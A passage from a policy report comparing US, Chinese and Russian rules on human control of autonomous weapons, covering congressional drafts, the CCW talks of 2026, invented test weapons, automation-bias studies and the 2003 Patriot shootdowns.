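| Intervening after launch | A weapon must stop or ask an operator if it can't finish within the intended time and area | Someone must be able to monitor and correct the system | Operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end its operation |
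| Software that only advises | Not covered | Covered if it uses AI | Planning attacks with AI requires human judgment |
| Senior review | Required by policy, with a waiver | Not mentioned | Written into law |

The change in the first row is larger than the similar wording suggests. The directive's central sentence is about design, so a well-designed weapon complies even if its operator never exercises any judgment. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise that judgment. NOTUS notes that the text still doesn't explain what this would look like. The Arms Control Association is more positive because the draft lists features that weapons must have, including a fail-safe that allows manual control and records of how the system selected its targets. Both are right, because the committee specified the equipment in some detail but didn't say how much judgment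 each attack requires.

Taken literally, the requirement for a way to intervene or end the operation would be stricter than anything in current American policy. It would seem to exclude the anti-aircraft missile in Horowitz's example, which nobody can call back. It would also exclude an American version of the late V2U. The Pentagon would surely try to interpret the requirement so that a built-in timer counts as a way to end the operation.

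The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be one of its most useful ideas, because little evidence about these weapons is available, even to Congress. The office in charge of operational testing would have to check that the weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. A separate clause would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It wouldn't stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had wanted to ban in her own bill.

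The House committee's version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon, but it deals more directly with targeting software. It would have the Pentagon revise the directive or its guidelines to cover AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said that planning a strike normally takes many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. Software may consider the same factors, but it's almost impossible to see how the software reached its conclusion.

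Such a rule would cover systems like Maven, which the directive leaves out. It might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because in that case people reportedly ignored warnings that the software displayed. A useful rule would therefore also have to specify what planners must do when a warning appears.

Neither version seems to have become law by the end of November. In June the Senate's bill had not reached the floor, and in its July/August issue the Arms Control Association described an "uncertain path" to final passage. The Senate draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, but in a memorandum of 30 November the Pentagon still treated legislation for such a command as uncertain.

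Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, is less worried than the Democrats about the new directive. He told NOTUS that it was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. His trust has some basis, since soldiers have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might harm their own side. He still supports a law, and thinks Congress could make a difference by requiring "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force.

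A report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives reasons for more caution. The office surveyed ten officials, each responsible for a weapon or tool that uses AI. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although Trump's definition of controllability depends on monitoring. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February.

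Ten projects are a small share of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and the guidelines are only a memorandum. Most of the teams had at least begun to follow them. Still, Horowitz's trust depends on people in the Pentagon having the time and staff to check reliability, and the survey suggests some don't.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, led by a four-star officer (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is meant to bring together the armed services' scattered drone programmes and buy unmanned systems faster. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. Each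 service will also set up its own component of the command, according to a report on an October meeting (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Hegseth called the team building the command Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English archers with longbows beat a larger French army. He compared the longbow to cheap, mass-produced drones that can destroy expensive older weapons. The comparison does not address who decides when a drone attacks.

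The team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set out a timetable in the memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation didn't pass.

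The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that American weapons should cost less than what they destroy. Neither this mission statement nor the timetable Vincent describes mentions human control, human judgment or the senior review. The directive still binds the command, as it does all the armed forces, and one would not expect a one-page memorandum about deadlines to include a rule on targeting.

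The omission may matter more once the command has the "service-like authorities" that Hegseth wants for it. If these include developing and buying weapons, the same headquarters could bring drones into service and use them in combat. Its commander would have strong reasons to see a slow review as a barrier, and the three officials who must approve autonomous weapons would be the main check from outside the command. The updated directive could confirm or reduce their role.

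## Declarations, UN votes and the Geneva talks, 2023 to November 2026

By December 2026 none of the three governments had accepted a binding international rule specific to autonomous weapons. The United States prefers voluntary texts, and Russia will accept a text that restates existing law. China says it wants a treaty eventually, but it abstains when other states try to start negotiations.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

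The United States launched its own voluntary text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in The Hague on 16 February 2023. Kathleen Hicks had signed the new Pentagon directive three weeks earlier. The final version of the declaration followed in November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

The declaration follows the directive closely. Governments that endorse it agree to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of military AI, and train people not to trust it too readily. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Personnel should exercise "appropriate care", which is at least as flexible as the American standard of human judgment. The declaration does not require anyone to approve individual targets.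 The United States therefore gave up nothing by endorsing it, while other states took on some new work because few of them had a policy like the Pentagon's.

The Trump administration doesn't seem to have withdrawn the American endorsement of the declaration, but it has done little in public to promote it. Its diplomats have instead worked to get a non-binding text from the CCW.

American and Chinese support for REAIM, a series of summits on military AI, has declined. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action". In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China were not among them. The organizers had not invited Russia to the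 first two summits.

None of these texts is binding, and the 2026 one mostly affirmed that people are responsible for AI weapons and that armies need clear chains of command. The United States had already accepted both ideas in the guiding principles of 2019. It therefore probably refused to sign more because it dislikes international commitments on AI than because it disagrees about human control.

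### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest promise by any of the three countries concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was new for China, but the United States had made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022. It had also included one in the first version of its Political Declaration before dropping it from the final text.

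The statement is easier to interpret than most promises of human control because it concerns a single decision. A government that let software order a nuclear launch would plainly break it. But it doesn't cover software that warns of an incoming attack or recommends a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide would depend heavily on both. The statement also isn't legally binding and provides no way to verify compliance.

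Russia has made no equivalent promise, although American officials publicly asked it to in 2024. Its published nuclear doctrine does, however, leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Russia also inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which can reportedly pass on launch orders if an attack has killed the country's leaders. Most accounts say that duty officers remain part of that process, and a Russian promise would be useful mainly because it would rule out removing them.

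### Votes in the General Assembly

UN General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, but the votes on them put governments' positions on record. Austria and other states have introduced a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where all member states can vote.

| Year | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
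|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Against | Against | Abstained |

Only the United States changed its vote, but the resolutions had also become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. The 2025 resolution referred to future negotiations. On 29 October 2026 the committee called on the CCW's parties to begin negotiating, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the UN documents. The Biden administration might also have objected to that call.

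The change of government probably explains more, though. On the day of the 2026 vote, 178 states also supported a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, and only the United States voted against it, so its objections weren't limited to the details of the autonomous weapons text. On autonomous weapons, the United States joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel in opposing negotiations that most of its allies supported.

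China's abstentions are consistent with its position that a treaty should come "when the conditions are mature". Abstaining lets China avoid either supporting negotiations or joining the small group that opposes them.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The GGE had until the end of 2026 to agree on the elements of an instrument. By August it had a draft, and more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were willing to use it as the starting point for a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) found that the draft captured much of the substance of the discussions and reflected areas where states had converged.

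Paragraph 36 was the most important passage for human control. It required limits like those in the Rolling text and a responsible chain of command to oversee the weapon, so that a person could judge whether its use was lawful and ethical. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to keep the paragraph.

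In the last week of the talks, the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions to a text that most countries supported, according to diplomats cited in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, a Reuters report (Le Poidevin, 2026). A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington had also formally approached at least six governments to win support. One diplomat took these approaches as a sign that the Americans were trying to reach consensus. That is possible, since a government that only wanted the talks to fail could have refused to agree.

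The Washington Post later published a fuller account, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays the Post's finding that the two countries' diplomats revised the text intensively in the final 15 hours. They met in private, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. A dispatch from China's state news agency, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), adds that each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

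The table compares the draft with the text that the GGE adopted on 4 September.

| Subject | Draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | "Predictable" and "reliable" removed; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
| Ethics | A person can assess ethical considerations as well as the law | Reference to ethics removed |
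| Targets chosen by AI | A person reviews them before a strike | Removed |
| Changes to the mission | Only a person can make them | France listed limits on such changes among the missing elements |
| Limits on the operation | Scale, type of target, time, area, number of attacks | Scale, type of target, time and area remain |
| Deactivation | Somebody must be able to do it | Remains, as far as feasible |

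The most important change was the loss of human review. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), another summary of the Post's report, says the deleted provision would have required people to review targets selected by artificial intelligence. Neither American nor Russian policy requires a human in the loop for such targets, so the two governments were defending positions they had held for years.

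The deletion of "reliable" is stranger, because President Trump's June memorandum requires the AI that American security agencies adopt to be reliable. According to 谭, the Post also noted that several of the deleted provisions resembled the directive. American diplomats thus helped to delete some standards that their own government applies at home. One explanation is that Washington doesn't want other states to judge its weapons by those standards. Another is that the Pentagon was rewriting the directive, and diplomats didn't want to commit to wording that it might soon drop. Russia was more consistent, since it had objected to "predictability" and "reliability" in its submission the year before.

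日本時事新聞 reports that the adopted text asks states to operate these weapons under responsible human command and to guard against biased data and automation bias. It also reports that the text repeats the 2019 principle on human responsibility. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegate from Italy said that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". That phrase is broad enough to cover a commander who sets limits before launch and then has no further contact with the weapon.

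The GGE also agreed for the first time on a description of the weapons it was discussing. The description keeps the draft's test of what a weapon can do by itself, and excludes weapons whose users determine the specific target and the timing of the attack. Russia and China accepted it, although it omits Russia's exclusion of munitions and China's five features. Both can still withdraw their acceptance because the description is provisional. A Turkish delegate stressed on the last evening that it was "without prejudice to future understandings", according to another United Nations transcript.

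Governments disagreed about the result a few days later, at the preparatory meeting for the review conference. An American delegate called the paragraphs on control and human judgment "critical advances in our collective thinking". Austria regretted that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute. Panama said the text no longer included guidance on how to apply human control in practice. The Red Cross later pointed out, in a paper summarized by 日本時事新聞, that the GGE hadn't agreed on the content of any new prohibition and had mostly confirmed general principles. The text didn't include a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, although the idea had wide support.

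The Austrian and Swiss complaints seem fair. But the United States, China and Russia have now all agreed that weapons that can attack on their own need limits on their targets, duration and area, which is more specific than anything in the 2019 guiding principles.

### Rival proposals for the next step

The CCW's review conference had to decide in November what to do with these elements. In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States favored a non-binding document, arguing that states could easily revise one as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. Nine days later, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining questions during negotiations instead of discussing them all again. A third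 proposal, in a conference document, would have allowed two years to negotiate a protocol. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's comparison of the texts.

| | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Conference document | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
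| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The American timetable would have been very slow for a technology that changes every few months. Washington's main argument for a non-binding text was that it would be faster because it would need no ratification, but the first version would have arrived two years after the seven states' draft protocol. A protocol also takes time to enter into force, but hardly enough to make the American route faster. The better argument for the American plan was that the legal and technical work is difficult. In September the American delegate had said that this work would need more detail than before, probably with subgroups of specialists and exchanges between states about their own practice.

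Support for a binding text was broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number of supporters at 98 midway through the conference. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so some may have been less committed than the campaign's headline suggests.

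### The review conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked its agenda. The dispute was over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had used procedure in a similar way in 2022 and 2023. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞's report on the final document, and it couldn't formally review how the treaty was working.

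*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the closed meetings. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Who objected to what is therefore less certain than the order of the drafts.

At the start of the week a clear majority backed the two-year plan for a protocol. By Thursday evening every operative part of it was in square brackets, which mark wording that hasn't been agreed. Some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and an "instrument or instruments" instead of a "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions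 to accept negotiations of any kind.

States that wanted a treaty then made several concessions during the night. The proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and that presumption was later dropped. At about two in the morning the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three neither was in the text.

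The decision, which Løvold quotes, is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE is to build on the elements from September and specify how the law of war applies to these weapons, what measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs further development. In its 2028 report, the group will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

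The 2023 mandate required the GGE only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). The new mandate is a modest advance because it calls for the instrument itself. But the GGE had 30 days of formal meetings to agree on the elements and will have 20 to write the instrument, so it could easily run out of time, especially if one delegation deliberately delays the work. Each year's ten days of meetings will cost about $349,000, less than a dozen Lancet drones, so money can't explain the short schedule.

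Officials and campaigners judged the outcome differently. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", JURIST reports. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described it as a "glass half full or half empty", according to ABC News. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy and that "diplomats are very slow".

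Meyer's explanation understates the part Russia and the United States played. The drafts got weaker because particular governments objected to particular words, while most of the other diplomats were ready to go faster. Russia appears to have been the more stubborn of the two on the last night, since all the objections to "negotiate" that Løvold reports were Russian. The United States also wanted to avoid committing to a treaty. India and Türkiye also favoured something closer to guidelines, according to Le Poidevin.

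### China's part in the talks

Accounts of the final week concentrate on Washington and Moscow and hardly mention China. In a statement of only a few sentences at the preparatory meeting in September, China had welcomed the GGE's report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, and hoped that states would reach "a mutually acceptable mandate" by consensus. It didn't ask for negotiations on a treaty or mention a ban. China (2025) was just as general about the review conference in its paper for the CCW meeting of November 2025, asking states to review how the convention was working and "decide on the way forward".

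China was cautious even though the GGE had agreed, with China's consent, on a characterization of the weapons, which arguably met one of the conditions that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set in 2025. China could have treated that as enough to begin negotiations, which would have left the United States and Russia more isolated. Instead it abstained in October on the resolution calling for negotiations. It can still say that a provisional description isn't a settled definition, or that conditions aren't ripe for some other reason, and nobody can prove otherwise because it has never listed all its conditions.

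China also gained from staying quiet. Xinhua's dispatch presented the September deletions as an American and Russian effort to weaken safety rules. As long as those two countries are willing to block a treaty, China can keep its reputation as a supporter of one without having to negotiate the details, including its demand that a banned weapon have all five features.

### Whether to leave the consensus forum

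Løvold concludes that states that want real rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* had already judged it "possible (bordering on likely)" that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something weaker than a legal instrument.

The case for moving the talks out of the CCW begins with its consensus rule, which lets any state that dislikes the GGE's draft block it in 2028, as it could in 2026. States that expect this have little reason to spend two more years diluting the text. In a forum that votes, a majority could adopt rules that have no chance in Geneva, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty outside the CCW after talks there stalled or produced weak rules. The United States,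 China and Russia joined neither treaty, but the treaties made the weapons harder to sell and to defend in public.

Several states that want progress still oppose moving the talks to another forum. South Africa asked in September for a clear mandate to negotiate, but warned in the same statement that a move would deepen divisions. South Korea wanted to keep all the major military powers involved, and Japan made a similar point. As 日本時事新聞 argues, a treaty without the United States, China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan and leave the weapons around it unregulated. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the landmine treaty for a similar reason, the threat from Russia.

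But staying in the CCW wouldn't solve that problem, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers, which China once proposed as a model, had 111 parties in May 2026, 17 fewer than the convention itself. The United States or Russia could therefore spend two years weakening a protocol on autonomous weapons and then decline to join it.

Short of a treaty, the consensus forum gets the major powers to agree on descriptions and minimum standards that other governments can hold them to. The September text is an example, despite the deletions. A treaty negotiated outside the forum could set a higher standard for everyone else, and perhaps make it embarrassing to sell or use a weapon that attacks people without human approval. States don't have to choose between the two, because they would do different things. The GGE meets again on 1 March 2027, and its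 mandate doesn't prevent the states that wanted a protocol from drafting one before then. Panama has suggested an intermediate route through Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on new protocols. Adopting a protocol there would still be difficult, because by custom that requires consensus too.

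## The three positions applied to the same weapons

The GGE has until 2028 to write its instrument. Until then, each government judges its own weapons by its own position. The table compares the positions as of early December 2026.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once somebody has activated it | For the weapons it would ban: lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve | Fully autonomous unmanned equipment, other than munitions, that works without any operator involvement |
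| Required human role | Designs must allow appropriate levels of human judgment | People must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | An operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene, but each state chooses the form of control |
| Who judges compliance | Three senior officials for some autonomous weapons, ordinary testers and lawyers for the rest | Each state | Each state |
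| Exceptions | Four classes exempt from senior review, and a waiver for urgent military need | Any weapon that lacks one of the five features escapes the ban | Munitions fall outside the definition |
| Published domestic rules | Directive 3000.09, with an update overdue | Apparently none | A general concept from 2022 |
| Preferred legal form | A non-binding document | A protocol, "when conditions are ripe" | Existing law |

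The columns aren't quite comparable, because the American one comes mostly from an internal order that binds the Pentagon, and the other two from papers that China and Russia wrote for diplomats.

### Four test weapons

The four weapons below are invented, though the first three resemble weapons already in use. The clauses applied to them come from the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, the 2022 paper in which China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and Russia's 2024 and 2025 submissions.

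| Weapon | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun that fires automatically at rockets | Allowed without senior review | Acceptable | Allowed |
| Drone that finishes an attack after jamming | Allowed without senior review | Not banned, but perhaps not acceptable either | Allowed |
| Munition that hunts one model of tank | Needs senior approval twice | Not banned, and acceptable if somebody can suspend it | Allowed |
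| Swarm that retrains itself and has no recall | Could hardly pass review | Not acceptable, but probably not banned | No clear answer |

**The base defence gun** guards an airbase. In automatic mode it fires at incoming rockets without an operator's approval, while an operator watches and can switch it off. Under the directive it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, but paragraph 1.2.d(2)(a) exempts it from senior review because it defends an installation "with personnel" against sudden or massed attacks and targets only equipment. The gun would lose that exemption if the army moved it to an unstaffed radar station.

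China's deciding clause is paragraph 13, which accepts highly autonomous weapons that people can suspend at any time. The gun meets this condition because it has an off switch. In paragraph 8, China also asks experts to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. But it sets no rules for these categories, so it would treat the gun no more leniently than an attack drone.

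Russia wouldn't count the gun as a lethal autonomous weapon, because an operator is involved. In its 2024 submission, it also opposed putting existing "highly automated military systems" into a special category for restrictions.

**The drone that finishes an attack.** An operator locks on to a truck, jamming cuts the link, and the drone follows the truck and hits it, much as the Molniya does. The directive's glossary classes this drone as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, and paragraph 1.2.d(1) exempts it from senior review. If the truck drives under trees and the drone loses it, a drone that then ends its attack is still semi-autonomous. One programmed to look for another truck of the same kind would be choosing a new target, and would need review. Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) also requires a weapon that can't finish its attack as intended to stop or get further input from the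 operator. A jammed drone can't contact the operator, so it would have to stop.

China's paper doesn't make clear whether the drone is acceptable. The ban doesn't cover it, because a person took part in the attack. But nobody can suspend it in its last seconds, so on a literal reading of paragraph 13, one of the most common weapons in Ukraine is unacceptable. China probably didn't mean this, since nobody can suspend an artillery shell either, but it hasn't explained what it did mean.

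Russia's definition excludes the drone both because it is a munition and because it has an operator. If the tracking software uses AI, the 2025 submission applies, in which Russia wrote that the control system "should provide for intervention". This drone allows intervention until the enemy jams the link, and Russia didn't specify whether the ability to intervene has to survive jamming.

**The tank-hunting munition.** An army sends a loitering munition without a radio link to find one model of tank in an area of 100 square kilometres. Under the American glossary the munition is autonomous, because it searches for a type of tank and not a particular formation. No exemption applies, so senior officials must review it under paragraph 1.2.c. Paragraph 4.1.c requires them to check its limits on time and area, but gives them no way to decide whether 100 square kilometres is too much. At Ukraine's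 average pre-war population density, about 7,000 people would live in that area, though many would have left if it were near the front.

China wouldn't ban the munition, but would accept it only with a recall signal. Paragraph 14 leaves the remaining safeguards to the state using the munition. Russia's 2024 definition excludes the munition because it is ordnance. Russia's 2025 submission counts limits on target type, duration and area as forms of human control, whether the area limit is 100 or 10,000 square kilometres.

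**The self-training swarm.** Fifty drones look for enemy vehicles, retrain their recognition software in flight on what they see, and share the results. Nobody can recall them. The directive has no clause on weapons that learn in flight, but the swarm would have difficulty meeting several of its general requirements. Section 3 requires tests after any change to a weapon in service, and nobody can run those tests on software that changes in flight. Paragraph 1.2.c(2) requires a new senior review if the algorithms become substantially different from those the officials approved. The officials could try to approve the learning process as a whole, but they would have to be confident about software that didn't exist yet.

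Paragraph 1.2.f(5) is the most direct obstacle to the swarm. It requires weapons with AI to be "governable", which includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Under a strict reading, this clause alone would rule out the swarm. It would also rule out Horowitz's anti-aircraft missile, which uses AI and cannot be recalled either. Under a looser reading, a timer that shuts the weapon down would meet the requirement.

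China's ban probably wouldn't cover this swarm, even though China seems to have written it with such a weapon in mind. The swarm is lethal, works without human control and can't be stopped, but it looks for vehicles, so it doesn't kill regardless of target. It is also uncertain whether its retraining counts as evolution, because to qualify, the weapon's abilities must grow beyond human expectations. In paragraph 12, China encourages states to work out more specific criteria for evolution.

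Russia's 2024 definition covers drones that fire missiles and fly home, but probably not drones that crash into their targets, which would count as munitions. Under the 2025 submission, either an operator or "the upper-level control system" should be able to intervene, and the software that coordinates the swarm might count as such a system. The clause on responsibility would be harder to satisfy, because the official who orders the mission must have adequate knowledge of how the weapon works, and the weapon may work differently by the time it attacks.

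### When a person must decide, and about how many targets

In these cases the last human decision comes when somebody switches the gun to automatic, locks on to the truck, or launches the munition. None of the three governments limits how much time may pass between that decision and the strike. The US directive requires appropriate care from anyone who authorizes, directs or operates a weapon, whether a general or the soldier at the screen. Russia puts the decision at the planning stage, and China doesn't specify when a person must approve an attack.

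A limit on the age of the commander's information wouldn't be hard to write. If the tank-hunting munition can fly for two hours, the commander's picture of the area may be more than two hours old when the munition dives. An army could set a maximum of ten minutes where civilians live and allow much longer over open sea. The text that the GGE adopted in September 2026 refers to limits on time and area but leaves the figures to each state.

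No government caps the number of targets either. The American definition of a specific target group requires the group to be discrete, but a discrete group can be large. An operator who draws a line around a column of 80 vehicles and presses a button has arguably selected all 80, even after looking closely at only three. Even this requirement does not apply to autonomous weapons, and a commander who launches 200 tank-hunting munitions may have made a single decision.

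### Worked example: 30 drones and one operator

Requiring a person to approve every target may not solve both problems, because that person may have little time to judge each one. Suppose one operator must approve artillery targets found by 30 scout drones. If each drone sends a proposed target every two minutes, the operator has four seconds for each.

Four seconds is enough time for a person to look at a picture and press a button, but not to check the target against another sensor or ask whether a vehicle is an ambulance. The table shows how many operators the army would need if each operator took longer.

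| Time per proposal | Drones one operator can handle | Operators needed for 30 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 30 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 4 | 8 |
| 2 minutes | 1 | 30 |

In ten minutes the drones propose 150 attacks. If one in 25 is wrong, an operator who catches four of the six mistakes still approves two bad attacks. These error rates are made up. Few battles would supply targets at this pace for long, but checking matters most during such short bursts.

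The real limit may be lower than the calculated one, because people can't work constantly at full capacity. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse and understood the situation less well. The researchers suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. For the operator of the 30 drones, that would leave 2.8 seconds per proposal. This comparison is rough, because redirecting a missile is a different task from judging a target.

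This operator would be in the loop for every attack, and nothing in the Chinese or Russian papers would require a slower pace. The directive requires interfaces that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", and a strict tester could reject a four-second pace for that reason. But the directive excludes unarmed drones and software that isn't a weapon. It may therefore not apply to this arrangement unless Congress extends it to targeting software, as the House committee has proposed.

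If an operator in the loop falls behind, the drones' targets may escape. With the operator on the loop, attacks that the operator hasn't looked at would go ahead. A commander who keeps losing targets therefore has a reason to move the operator from in the loop to on the loop, and under the Chinese and Russian positions nobody outside the army would have to approve the change. The Pentagon would probably have to put a weapon with the new mode through senior review, unless the weapon was exempt.

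### Experiments on automation bias

Even an operator with enough time may trust the machine too readily. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students watch gauges and do other tasks in a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that was usually right, and they knew the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report a problem the gauges showed, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about two-thirds of the time.

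Professionals also follow automation when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator with a false engine fire warning that the other instruments didn't support. The pilots shut the engine down anyway, and some later remembered signs of fire that hadn't been there. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with. All three governments rely heavily on the principle that a person is responsible, but this study suggests that assigning responsibility may not be enough to make people check the automation.

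The largest of these experiments used a military task. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too readily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short training course could make them worse at supervising a weapon than no training.

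These studies show that a person added as a safeguard catches fewer of the machine's errors than one might expect, particularly if the machine is usually right. None of the participants was choosing whether to kill anybody, however, and a soldier might take more care, or be more frightened and take less. The studies also don't show that people do better without machines. An operator who accepts every suggestion from software that is right 95 per cent of the time will make fewer mistakes than a tired person who is right 80 per cent of the time.

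### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and damaged it without hurting anyone.

In the first shootdown, a Patriot hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's identification signal didn't correct the mistake. The crew approved the shot, and both airmen died. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide and lacked its full communications equipment. It also found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to "trust the Patriot system". If the crew had waited, the computer would probably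 have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

On 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The computer displayed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, but nobody gave an order to shoot. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

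The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was in the loop, while the crew that fired on the Hornet was on the loop without fully realizing it. The first crew had fifteen times as long to decide as the operator in the worked example, and only one target to consider. A 2005 Defense Science Board review concluded that Patriot operations were too automatic and recommended giving operators more awareness and control.

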